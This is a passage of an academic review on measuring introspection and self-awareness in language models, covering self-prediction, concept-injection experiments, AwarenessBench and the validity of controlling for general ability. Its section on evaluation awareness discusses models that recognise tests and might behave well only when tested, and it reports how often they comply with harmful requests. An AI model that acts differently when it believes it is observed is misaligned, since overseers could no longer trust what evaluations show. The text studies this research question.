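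Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also found no self-advantage. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In the first study, each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, evidently judging by the style of the sentence.

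In the second study, other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. They did as well as the model that had written the sentence, but none did better than chance. This makes the comparison less informative, because a floor effect hides any difference between a model judging its own sentence and one judging another model's, as it did when nearly all the apes in Arnhem scored zero with the mirror. Temperature is also an unusual internal state, because the software applies it after the model has calculated its word probabilities. The model can only infer the setting from the words that come out, so failing this test is weak evidence about whether a model can report states it computes itself.

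### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from what the model has to predict. Li and colleagues and Binder and colleagues mainly asked about a single answer to a single prompt, which a model could find by self-simulation. In the hint task, for example, Qwen could answer the question as if the hint were absent. But no single computation contains a model's rate of sycophancy across a whole subject. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can connect a model's reports to something it computes while processing a prompt, but can teach it a rate only as a fact about itself. When they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

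The claims studied by Karvonen and colleagues fall between these cases. Each concerns one prompt, but the behaviour is a feature of a long, open-ended response, and the label depends on how often the behaviour occurs over many attempts. A model would have to simulate whole responses to both versions of the prompt before answering yes or no. The researchers offer two other explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, since the sycophancy result from 2024 was also negative. Alternatively, a varied set of behaviours may require more training data, because both models must learn how the target generally behaves before private information can make a difference.

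Self-simulation does not explain every positive result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and others as the most carefully controlled in this field. Plunkett and others fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between flats, refrigerators and other goods on behalf of 100 imaginary people. For each person, they picked random weights for five attributes, and showed the models only choices that followed from those weights. The models' reports of how much they weighed each attribute correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights behind their choices. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so general knowledge of what buyers want can't explain the result.

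A preference that holds across many choices is closer to a disposition than to one answer, so models can sometimes report dispositions. But training had given these models simple, strong preferences over five numerical attributes, which may be much easier to report than a tendency to give in to users. The result also depends on who counts as an outside observer, because anyone who had seen enough of the model's choices could have calculated the weights, as the researchers did, while seeing only the question would not have been enough.

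The choice of outside model matters as well, because some models resemble the target more than others. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what individual patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, but two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from another family, scored 70.3. A researcher who had tested only Qwen3-8B as the outside model would have found a self-advantage that disappears when the target is compared with its relatives.

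Similarity seems to explain this better than self-knowledge. To describe a pattern from inside Llama, Qwen first has to learn how Llama encodes information, while the relatives already use nearly the same encoding. When Li and colleagues gave the much larger Llama-3.1-70B a head start in translating the encoding, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, though it stayed far behind on some harder patterns. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are and finds no sign of introspection. Without this control, researchers comparing models could mistake a model's similarity to itself for self-knowledge.

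### Detecting a concept injected into the model

Besides comparing observers, researchers can test a model's reports of its internal states by changing a state and checking whether the report changes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation, a method called concept injection.

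The prompt told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect one. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below the 20% success rate.

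The visible prompt is the same with and without an injection, so neither general knowledge of AI nor clues in the text can explain the difference. The model must also report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it cannot infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey also tested whether injections just make a model say yes, and found that they did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers no. An injection might also lead the model to claim a detection as a way to bring up the concept, so he tried a prompt that invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

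In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether models mistake an injected concept for something they have read by injecting a concept while they processed an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked what they were thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence when asked for the text. All the models performed well above chance.

Lindsey concludes that current models have some "functional introspective awareness", but stresses that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. His definition requires that the report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, that this influence not pass through the model's own output, and that the model represent the state as its own before reporting it. He says that his experiments do not directly show that models meet the last requirement, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. He also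 warns that models may invent details, such as calling the injected thought intense or intrusive.

### Input-only classifiers

Singh and colleagues question two kinds of experiment on internal states. In the first, researchers sort sentences into groups according to the model's activations, show the model examples with their group labels, and ask it to label new sentences. If the groups also differ in meaning, the model could succeed without access to its activations, by learning the labels as it would learn to sort reviews into good and bad.

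To test this rival explanation, they used input-only classifiers, simple programs that receive the fixed numerical code for each word before the model has processed the words in context. These classifiers cannot have information about the model's later states. In an experiment on sentences about right and wrong, the classifiers matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy. In another, the model had to report how strongly it held a belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three categories 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one. A classifier given only the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time.

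A model can therefore pass these tests without privileged access. It might still have some, because the model and the classifier can be equally accurate while getting different cases right. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model's labels add information beyond the classifier's labels, just as a partial correlation holds a rival trait constant.

Singh and colleagues also removed the link between labels and meaning by deriving the labels from an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. Accuracy fell almost to what always choosing the more common label would achieve. This supports their explanation of the original success, but is weaker evidence that the model has no access to its states. A person can report being in pain without being able to report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons, and a model might likewise have access only to states that matter to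 its processing.

### Unusual prompts

The second kind of experiment, concept injection, avoids this problem because it changes the model's activations but not its input. Singh and colleagues raise a different alternative explanation, that the model is sensitive to anything unusual. In the original experiment, the trials with injections were the only ones in which anything was unusual, so a model with this general sensitivity would detect the injections without recognising them as changes to its activations.

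They therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that detects altered activations should not report an injection in these trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported one, although they had reproduced the Claude pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. That version of the test allowed only two answers, an injected thought or nothing unusual, and neither described the situation well.

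A fairer version of the test added a third answer, for manipulation through the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose the answer for altered activations too often, while Qwen-3-32B tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-answer test. For these models, detecting an injection is not evidence that they can tell altered activations from a strange prompt.

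The implications for Claude are less clear. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey tested, and his comparison of injected concepts with text suggests that those models can sometimes tell the two apart. But the text in his experiment was an ordinary sentence, whereas the unusual prompt pushes the model towards a concept just as an injection does. Naming the concept correctly does not settle the question either, since a model could notice that something is odd, answer yes, and then name the concept because the injection makes that word more likely.

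### A weaker notion of introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score on the three-way test would not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, the model must also represent its internal state as its own, which they call second-order computation. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports would be accurate and would depend on an internal state that the text does not reveal, but nobody would say that the rule monitors itself.

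Defenders of a functional definition of introspection can reply that they claim only a reliable internal link between a state and a report. Singh and colleagues concede that the researchers they criticise use such a definition. In an injection trial, nothing in the text reveals the change, so a correct detection has to come from the model's internal processing. Even a general signal of unusual processing carries information about the model's state and could help people notice when something has gone wrong inside it. A model that confuses an injection with a strange prompt may be detecting a real change but misidentifying its source, much as people misjudge where their thoughts come from.

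Researchers disagree about how weak the functional notion of introspection should be. Song and colleagues criticise a definition by Comşa and Shanahan, under which any accurate report of an internal state counts as introspection if that state caused it. They imagine an experimenter taking a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, which would count under that definition. Lindsey's version excludes this case because it requires the information to travel inside the model rather than through something that anyone could read.

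Song and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Concept injection might fail this standard if the outsider can read the activations, because detecting an injection might then take very little computation. It passes if the outsider sees only the text.

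The functional reply is strongest when it claims only that some models sometimes detect an unusual internal state. The evidence supports this, and Lindsey claims little more. It doesn't yet support the claim that models recognise the state as their own. Singh and colleagues suggest how to look for this. Researchers could make injections that leave the overall size of the activations unchanged, and produce large activations without an injection, to find out whether the model reports the injection or the size. They could also check whether the model uses the signal for anything else, such as becoming more cautious about its answers while its activations are disturbed.

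## Awareness benchmarks compared with general capability in language models

Tests of self-prediction and concept injection each examine one ability, while an awareness benchmark combines many tasks into a single score and ranks models by it. The main alternative explanation for a high score is general capability, a language model's overall performance on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests. A more capable model follows instructions better, knows more about AI systems and makes fewer mistakes, so it will probably score higher on almost any test, including one meant to measure awareness.

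### How much ordinary benchmarks have in common

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and each benchmark's correlation with that factor (its loading) was above .76. If two benchmarks share only this factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so any two of the ten should correlate at about .58 or more (.76 × .76), regardless of what they were designed to measure.

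Other samples give similar results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews a study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was .56, and another of 591 models in which it was .73. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests, though this figure comes from only 19 models. It also reports almost no correlation (.04) between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge, but this exception may be unreliable because the paper included correlations based on as few as five models.

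In research on people, a correlation of .40 between two tests of the same trait may be ordinary evidence of convergent validity. Between two awareness benchmarks for language models, however, it would not be evidence of a separate trait, because tests of unrelated subjects usually correlate more strongly than that across models.

### The design of AwarenessBench

The broadest attempt to measure awareness separately from capability is from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*. They tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 functions in four dimensions:

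- Metacognition has three functions: identifying which facts in a problem the model used, judging its confidence, and rating its own thinking on a human questionnaire.
- Self-awareness has four: knowing whether it can answer a question, knowing what an AI cannot do, recognising its own writing, and giving stable answers about its preferences.
- Social awareness covers other people's beliefs, implied meanings, cultural norms and social cues.
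- Situational awareness covers cause and effect, misuse, planning, and whether a text comes from testing, training or real use.

The overall score is the average of the four dimensions, so half of it comes from tasks such as reading stories about people and planning how to stack blocks, most of which require no representation of oneself. Scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. The models date from spring 2024 to August 2025. Even the newest came out a year before the benchmark, so the ranking is of little use for judging current models.

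### The case for a separate trait

Li and colleagues observe that more advanced models tend to score higher on awareness, but they conclude that awareness is distinct from general capability. To measure capability, they use GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They give no correlation coefficient between awareness and either measure. Their main evidence is that models with similar capability can have very different awareness scores. For example, they report that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have nearly the same Elo rating but differ by 24.2 points in awareness.

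This 24.2-point gap between DeepSeek-R1, which scored 64.2, and the other model can't be right, because the highest and lowest of the 18 overall scores are only 20.3 points apart. An appendix gives the two models 61.2 and 44.2, a gap of 17.0. Those scores leave out the functions that the researchers did not give to a human comparison group, but even without those functions the best and worst models are only 23.4 points apart, still less than 24.2.

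A gap of 17 points is still large, but it is weak evidence of a separate trait. Suppose that awareness scores and Elo ratings correlated at .70. The appendix scores have a standard deviation of 7.4, so the difference between two models with equal Elo ratings would have a standard deviation of

7.4 × √(2 × (1 − .70²)) ≈ 7.5 points

If the scores are roughly normal, about one such pair in 45 would then differ by 17 or more. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and the researchers highlighted the widest gap they found, so that gap is compatible with a strong correlation.

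A correlation of .70 would not show that the traits differ either, because measurement error alone could produce it if each test had a reliability of .70. The human comparison gives an idea of the noise. It used a 153-question subset that Li and colleagues chose partly for its agreement with the full benchmark, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 5 points on the full benchmark and lost by 7 on the subset. If the gap between the same two models can shift by 12 points between versions of one test, a mismatch between that test and Elo ratings need not reflect a separate trait.

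Some comparisons within the benchmark suggest that capability matters a good deal. In the appendix scores, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, is 14.9 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which does not. GPT-5 Thinking is 13.6 points ahead of GPT-5 Chat. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from reasoning.

### Scores that require no self-knowledge

Two of the functions that concern the model itself reuse all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, the same ones that served as the outside measure of capability. The researchers added 255 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. In the knowledge-boundary task, the model answers a question and then says, in a separate conversation, whether it knows how to solve it. The score is

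(right answers it said it knew + wrong answers it said it didn't know) ÷ all questions

A model that always says yes earns a knowledge-boundary score equal to its accuracy. If it gets 80% of the GPQA questions and 10% of the harder questions right, or 41% overall, it scores 41. If further training raises its accuracy to 90% on the GPQA questions and 40% on the harder ones, its score rises to 62, although it still says yes to every question. With the same gains in accuracy, a model that always says no would fall from 59 to 38. The score therefore depends on capability even when the replies contain no information about what the model knows.

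On the knowledge-boundary task, a model that tossed a coin would score 50 on average, whatever its accuracy. Li and colleagues list the random baseline as 20.2, which makes weak results look good. In the appendix, where this is the only task representing self-awareness, 13 of the 18 models scored below 50, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 23.6. These models probably claimed to know nearly every answer and got most of them wrong. If so, their "self-awareness" scores were close to their accuracy.

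High scores are also ambiguous. The imagined model would score 86 if it answered yes to every GPQA question and no to every question from the harder exam. It could do this by detecting which questions look difficult, which is a public mechanism in Hampton's sense, so the task needs a cross-model control.

The confidence task has a different flaw. Its score measures calibration but not sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. A model that is right 41% of the time and reports 41% confidence on every question gets a perfect 100, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

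If a model's confidence is fixed, this score depends on its accuracy, although Li and colleagues describe the score as entirely independent of whether the original answers are correct. A model that always reports 90% confidence would score 51 at 41% accuracy and 72 at 62% accuracy. A measure of sensitivity corrected for skill, such as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, is meant to remove this kind of dependence.

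Other items test knowledge of AI in general, such as whether the model needs three meals a day to live. A model can answer correctly if all it knows about itself is that it is an AI, which the instructions already state. Models did unusually well on this function, and the researchers suspect that safety training and developers' default instructions contributed.

### Agreement within AwarenessBench

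If the benchmark measures how models represent themselves, metacognition and self-awareness should agree more closely with each other than with the other two dimensions. The appendix scores allow a check. These are the correlations across the 18 models, with the knowledge-boundary task standing in for self-awareness:

| | Metacognition | Self-awareness | Social awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | .15 | – | – |
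| Social awareness | .29 | .74 | – |
| Situational awareness | .31 | .45 | .61 |

The two dimensions that concern the model itself have the lowest correlation in the table (.15, 95% confidence interval about −.34 to .58), even though the knowledge-boundary and confidence tasks use the same questions. Self-awareness correlates most strongly with social awareness (.74, interval about .42 to .90), which consists of multiple-choice questions about other people. The estimates are rough because there are so few models, but the pattern is the opposite of what Campbell and Fiske required. General capability could explain the .74 correlation by itself if both dimensions had loadings of .86 on it, which would not be unusual for a benchmark.

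Correlations between individual functions ranged from −.70 to .91. Identifying the facts used in a problem, the questionnaire, and stable preferences each correlated negatively with most of the other functions. All three are among the seven that concern the model itself. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of uneven development, and say that models tend to get worse at monitoring their own reasoning and maintaining a stable self-image as their overall awareness improves.

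The scoring rules suggest simpler explanations. The researchers scored the first of these functions only on problems that a model had solved. Strong models therefore had to explain their reasoning on harder problems than weak models did, which could produce a negative correlation with capability even if stronger models were no worse at monitoring themselves. On the questionnaire, a higher self-rating counts as better metacognition, so a model that agrees with everything scores well. To test for stable preferences, the researchers asked questions such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" ten times and rewarded repeated answers. A model whose output varies little would score highly whether or not it has a self-image.

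### Recognising a test

One function in AwarenessBench touches on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This matters for safety because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness in 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some models are counted twice in the 37, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off.

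In the basic task, each model read 500 conversations and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the probability that the model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives .50. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored .714, compared with .819 for human readers. Scores rose by only about .07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, whereas training a model to follow instructions added .05 to .17.

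The slow rise in evaluation recognition with model size is weaker discriminant evidence than it appears, because size is a poor proxy for capability. When Kearns used parameter counts to predict the scores of several thousand models on 19 reasoning tasks, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Instruction training improves performance on many tests without adding parameters, so capability gained through training could still explain which models recognise evaluations.

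A control for format did more damage. Evaluations often look like exam questions and real requests usually look like chat, so a model can tell them apart by layout alone. Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts in which evaluations and real requests each appear in both benchmark style and casual style. Several of the better performers then fell to about chance or below:

| Model | Ordinary conversations | Format separated from context |
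|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | .676 | .508 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | .675 | .459 |
| Qwen3 4B, no reasoning | .667 | .541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | .644 | .491 |

Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled over 90% of the evaluations written in benchmark style but almost none of the real requests written in that style, so they were evidently sorting prompts by style. A model with only one billion parameters had the highest score on the controlled set, .622.

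The researchers then correlated each pair of their six measures across models. If all six measured one trait, models that did well on one should have done well on the rest, but only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Recognition in ordinary conversations correlated −.18 with recognition on the format-controlled set. With 32 models, the confidence interval runs from about −.50 to .18, so the data rule out even a modest correlation of .40. The interval would be wider if it allowed for the similarity of related models, but the estimate would still be negative.

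This is a failure of convergent validity. A floor effect is a plausible cause, because hardly any model could do the controlled task. Noise is unlikely, since the controlled scores are based on thousands of prompts. Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three loosely connected abilities. But the format control supports the view that in many models the basic task measures sensitivity to layout, which should not count as a kind of awareness.

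A third measure used the models' activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a simple classifier separated evaluation prompts from real ones almost perfectly (.98 or higher), even after rewording cut the model's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. The activations therefore carried information that the model's answers did not reflect. This alone does not show awareness, because a classifier can detect any consistent difference between two sets of prompts. Across models, the strength of this kind of signal was unrelated to recognition in ordinary conversations (−.11).

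Only one correlation was significant, and it was strong (−.79). Models that were better at recognising evaluations changed their responses to harmful requests less when the researchers reframed the requests. The correlation was −.77 after the researchers controlled for model size, and −.74 among instruction-trained models alone. With p below .001, it is unlikely to be due to chance, even across 15 tests.

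This correlation is harder to interpret. If recognising a test led models to behave differently, the models that were better at recognising tests should have changed more, but they changed less. The framing measure may also not reflect test recognition. On average, models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. These opposite cues had nearly the same effect, which suggests that models were reacting to a warning that the answer mattered. Thorough training could explain the correlation by making a model both more consistent in its refusals and better at telling tests from real conversations. Controlling for model size would not rule this out.

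### How often benchmark authors check validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The reviewers accepted either data or an argument, such as a claim that the tasks resembled real work. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

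Agreement between similar benchmarks can be evidence of convergent validity, but general capability will make most benchmarks agree anyway. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting the scores for it. For the knowledge-boundary task, that would mean reporting each model's accuracy alongside its score, and comparing that score with the scores a model would get by always answering yes or always answering no.

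### Separating capability from model size

Kearns shows how to make such adjustments statistically across many tests at once, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two subtasks was .64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's parameter count and correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation fell to .48, so size explained some of the agreement between subtasks but far from all of it.

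The full method, called the structured capabilities model, has two layers. Size influences a small number of underlying capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability = weight × log(parameters) + a part that size doesn't explain

score = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to that test

Ordinary factor analysis has only the second layer, so a factor it finds may mostly reflect model size. Kearns also rescaled the scores to account for guessing and for slower progress near 100%. On a two-option test, for example, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 60% to 68%.

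Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the subtasks shared, while the three largest factors from the new method explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and that treating it as a general ability was a mistake. But rescaling the scores without adding size to the model gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. The three new factors were still related to size, and the .48 left after controlling for size is a substantial correlation between tests of quite different skills.

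The method did somewhat better at predicting scores on a subtask left out of the analysis, with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading alternative and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant.

None of the 19 subtasks measures self-awareness. To apply the method to self-awareness, researchers would give many models several awareness tests in different formats, along with ordinary reasoning tests. If the awareness tests still formed a separate factor after the analysis accounted for model size and the other capabilities, that would be much better evidence of a separate trait than two models with similar Elo ratings. AwarenessBench has 18 models, which is far too few for this analysis, and more than half are commercial models whose developers have not published their parameter counts.

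## When a correlation with intelligence counts against a test

Kearns's proposal and the partial correlations in the invented matrix both involve removing the effect of general ability before looking for self-awareness. That would be a mistake if self-awareness requires general ability. Children with a mental age below about 15 months rarely pass the mirror mark test. The correlation would be the same whether the test partly measures mental age or children can't represent their own appearance until their minds have developed that far.

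Whether a correlation counts against a test depends on the definition of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a creativity test that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with laboratory problems that require some creativity, the relevant share has a tentative lower limit of 36% (.60 squared) and an upper limit of 84%. A psychologist who thought that people need knowledge to be creative would have no reason to subtract the 16%.

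Defining self-awareness as the capacity to represent oneself does not settle whether self-awareness is independent of intelligence, so researchers have to argue for one view or the other.

### The case for controlling for intelligence

One view is that a self-awareness test adds nothing unless it predicts other measures of self-awareness after researchers control for intelligence. Psychologists call this incremental validity. If two self-awareness tests correlate only because intelligent subjects do well on both, there is no need to assume a further trait. Thorndike's social intelligence test shows why this requirement is reasonable, since its subtests correlated no more strongly with one another than with an intelligence test.

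This requirement is easier to meet by accident than it looks. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only .40, reduced it only to .33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation remained significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

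An intelligence test is also an imperfect measure. Suppose two self-awareness tests have nothing in common except that each correlates .60 with true intelligence, so that they correlate at .36 with each other. If the researchers' intelligence test has a reliability of .70, it will correlate about .502 with each self-awareness test (.60 × √.70), and the partial correlation will be

(.36 − .502 × .502) ÷ (1 − .502²) ≈ .14

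when it should be zero. With 100 subjects, about 30% of studies would find this spurious remainder statistically significant. With 1,000 subjects, over 99% would. Larger samples make the error worse because they detect the leftover effect of intelligence more reliably. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that estimate the error in each measure, as Marsh and colleagues do for the multitrait-multimethod matrix, and warn that such models often need surprisingly large samples.

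### When control removes part of self-awareness

On the opposing view, self-awareness may require a general ability to represent things, which intelligence tests also measure. The secondary representation hypothesis about apes is one version of this view. If this view is right, controlling for intelligence removes part of what the researcher wants to measure, much as controlling for leg strength would remove part of sprinting ability.

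The two views correspond to different causal diagrams, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

- **Contamination:** self-awareness → test scores ← intelligence
- **Dependence:** intelligence → self-awareness → test scores

If intelligence affects the scores but not self-awareness (contamination), controlling for it is right. If intelligence affects the scores only by producing self-awareness (dependence), controlling for it means comparing only subjects of equal intelligence, which removes every difference in self-awareness that intelligence produced.

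Correlations alone may not distinguish the two. Suppose two self-awareness tests correlate at .50 with each other, and each correlates .50 with a perfectly reliable intelligence test:

| | Contamination | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the self-awareness tests | .50 | .50 |
| Correlation of each with intelligence | .50 | .50 |
| Correlation between the tests after controlling for intelligence | .33 | .33 |
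| Share of each test's variance due to self-awareness | 25% | 50% |

If intelligence contaminates the tests, self-awareness and intelligence each account for a quarter of the variance in each test, and together they produce the correlation of .50. If self-awareness depends on intelligence, intelligence accounts for half the variance in self-awareness, which accounts for half the variance in each test. The correlation between the tests is then due entirely to self-awareness, and controlling for intelligence wrongly removes part of it. If intelligence affects the scores in both ways, self-awareness accounts for between 25% and 50% of the variance in each test.

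Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, argue that researchers should propose and defend a causal diagram before choosing what to control for, because the wrong control can make an estimate less accurate than no control at all. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, warns against controlling for two kinds of variable. One is a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. If children who notice their own mistakes learn faster, and so do better on other tests, their measured intelligence is partly an effect of self-awareness, and controlling for it hides that effect.

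A collider is a common effect of two causes. Suppose apes complete a long training programme only if they are very intelligent or very good at monitoring themselves. Among those that finish, the less intelligent ones will tend to be good at monitoring themselves, since otherwise they would have dropped out. A study of only these apes could find a negative correlation between two abilities that are unrelated in the species as a whole.

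If intelligence completely determined self-awareness, controlling for intelligence would leave no correlation between two self-awareness tests, even if both measured self-awareness perfectly. Someone who insists on incremental validity can answer that a self-awareness test would then add no information to an intelligence test. That is a good reason not to use both, but it isn't evidence that the self-awareness test measures the wrong thing. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. If self-awareness varied exactly with intelligence, one might doubt that psychology needs a separate construct without doubting the test.

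### Matching subjects on intelligence

Researchers can compare subjects who are equally intelligent but differ in self-awareness according to independent evidence. If their scores differ, the test must measure something besides intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar argument by Porteus about planning. He found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, and concluded that the maze test was the better measure of planfulness. A self-awareness researcher might look for people whose injuries have made them worse at noticing their own errors without lowering their intelligence test scores.

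Such a result would not show whether intelligence contributes to self-awareness. To test that, researchers would need to make the reverse comparison, between subjects who are equally self-aware but differ in intelligence. In the numerical example, these subjects' scores would still correlate about .58 with intelligence under contamination, and not at all under dependence. But researchers cannot match subjects on self-awareness itself. If they matched them on the other self-awareness test instead, the correlation would be .33 under either diagram, because that test is related to intelligence in the same way. They need a measure of self-awareness that they already have reason to think intelligence does not affect directly.

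Matching on intelligence can also mislead when a condition affects both intelligence and the trait being tested. In *Why IQ is not a covariate in cognitive studies of neurodevelopmental disorders*, Dennis, Francis and colleagues (2009) point out that children with neurodevelopmental disorders never had a period of normal development, so their IQ always reflects the condition to some extent, unlike the IQ an adult had before a stroke. Matching these children with others on IQ may therefore remove some of the condition's own effects.

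*Quantifying the resolution of spatial and temporal representation in children*, a study of children with a genetic deletion, shows how much controlling for IQ can change the results. When the researchers added IQ to their statistical model, nothing in it significantly predicted performance on the timing tasks any longer. IQ may explain the original differences, or controlling for it may have removed part of the deletion's effect on children's sense of time. The same doubt applies to matching autistic children on mental age. Matching is a sensible way to test whether general delay is enough to explain failures on the mirror test, but it can't show autism's total effect on self-recognition if autism also affects mental age.

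### Training one ability and not the other

Training provides stronger evidence because the researcher changes one of the causes. Cronbach and Meehl considered retesting after an experimental intervention more powerful than retesting after uncontrolled experiences. They also repeated Gulliksen's point that if coaching for an intelligence test improves a pupil's thinking at school as well as the score, the change in score counts in favour of the test, but if only the score improves, the test measures test-taking.

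Researchers could have one group of children practise predicting which questions they will get wrong, while another group practises ordinary puzzles. If the first group improves on several self-awareness tests but not on an intelligence test, the self-awareness tests respond to something separate from intelligence. If practice with puzzles raises scores on one self-awareness test but not on the others, that test probably rewards puzzle-solving directly. If it raises scores on all of them, self-awareness may depend on intelligence, or all the tests may reward puzzle-solving. To tell which, the researchers would need to include a self-awareness test that requires very little problem-solving.

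The laser-trained macaques groomed at the mirror without being taught to, which meets part of Gulliksen's standard. But to learn anything about intelligence from such an experiment, researchers would also have to give the animals an unrelated problem-solving task before and after training.

This kind of experiment is much easier with language models. Researchers can make identical copies of a model, train one to predict its own behaviour and another to predict a different model's behaviour, and give both the same reasoning tests. Because the copies start out identical, any later differences must come from the training. But it is hard to change only the intended ability, because training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is describing.

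### Tasks that differ only in whether they concern the self

A third design varies the task rather than the subjects. In the trolley task, for example, the obstacle is either the toddler's own body or a heavy object. The generic-subject control for language models is another example. The two versions of each task should require similar general intelligence, so a difference in performance is more likely to be specific to the self.

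Cronbach and Meehl give an early example of what can go wrong without such a comparison. Psychologists had measured empathy by asking a judge to observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so an accurate prediction was not evidence of insight into that particular person. Similarly, when a language model predicts its own behaviour from its beliefs about AI systems, an accurate prediction is not evidence of insight into itself.

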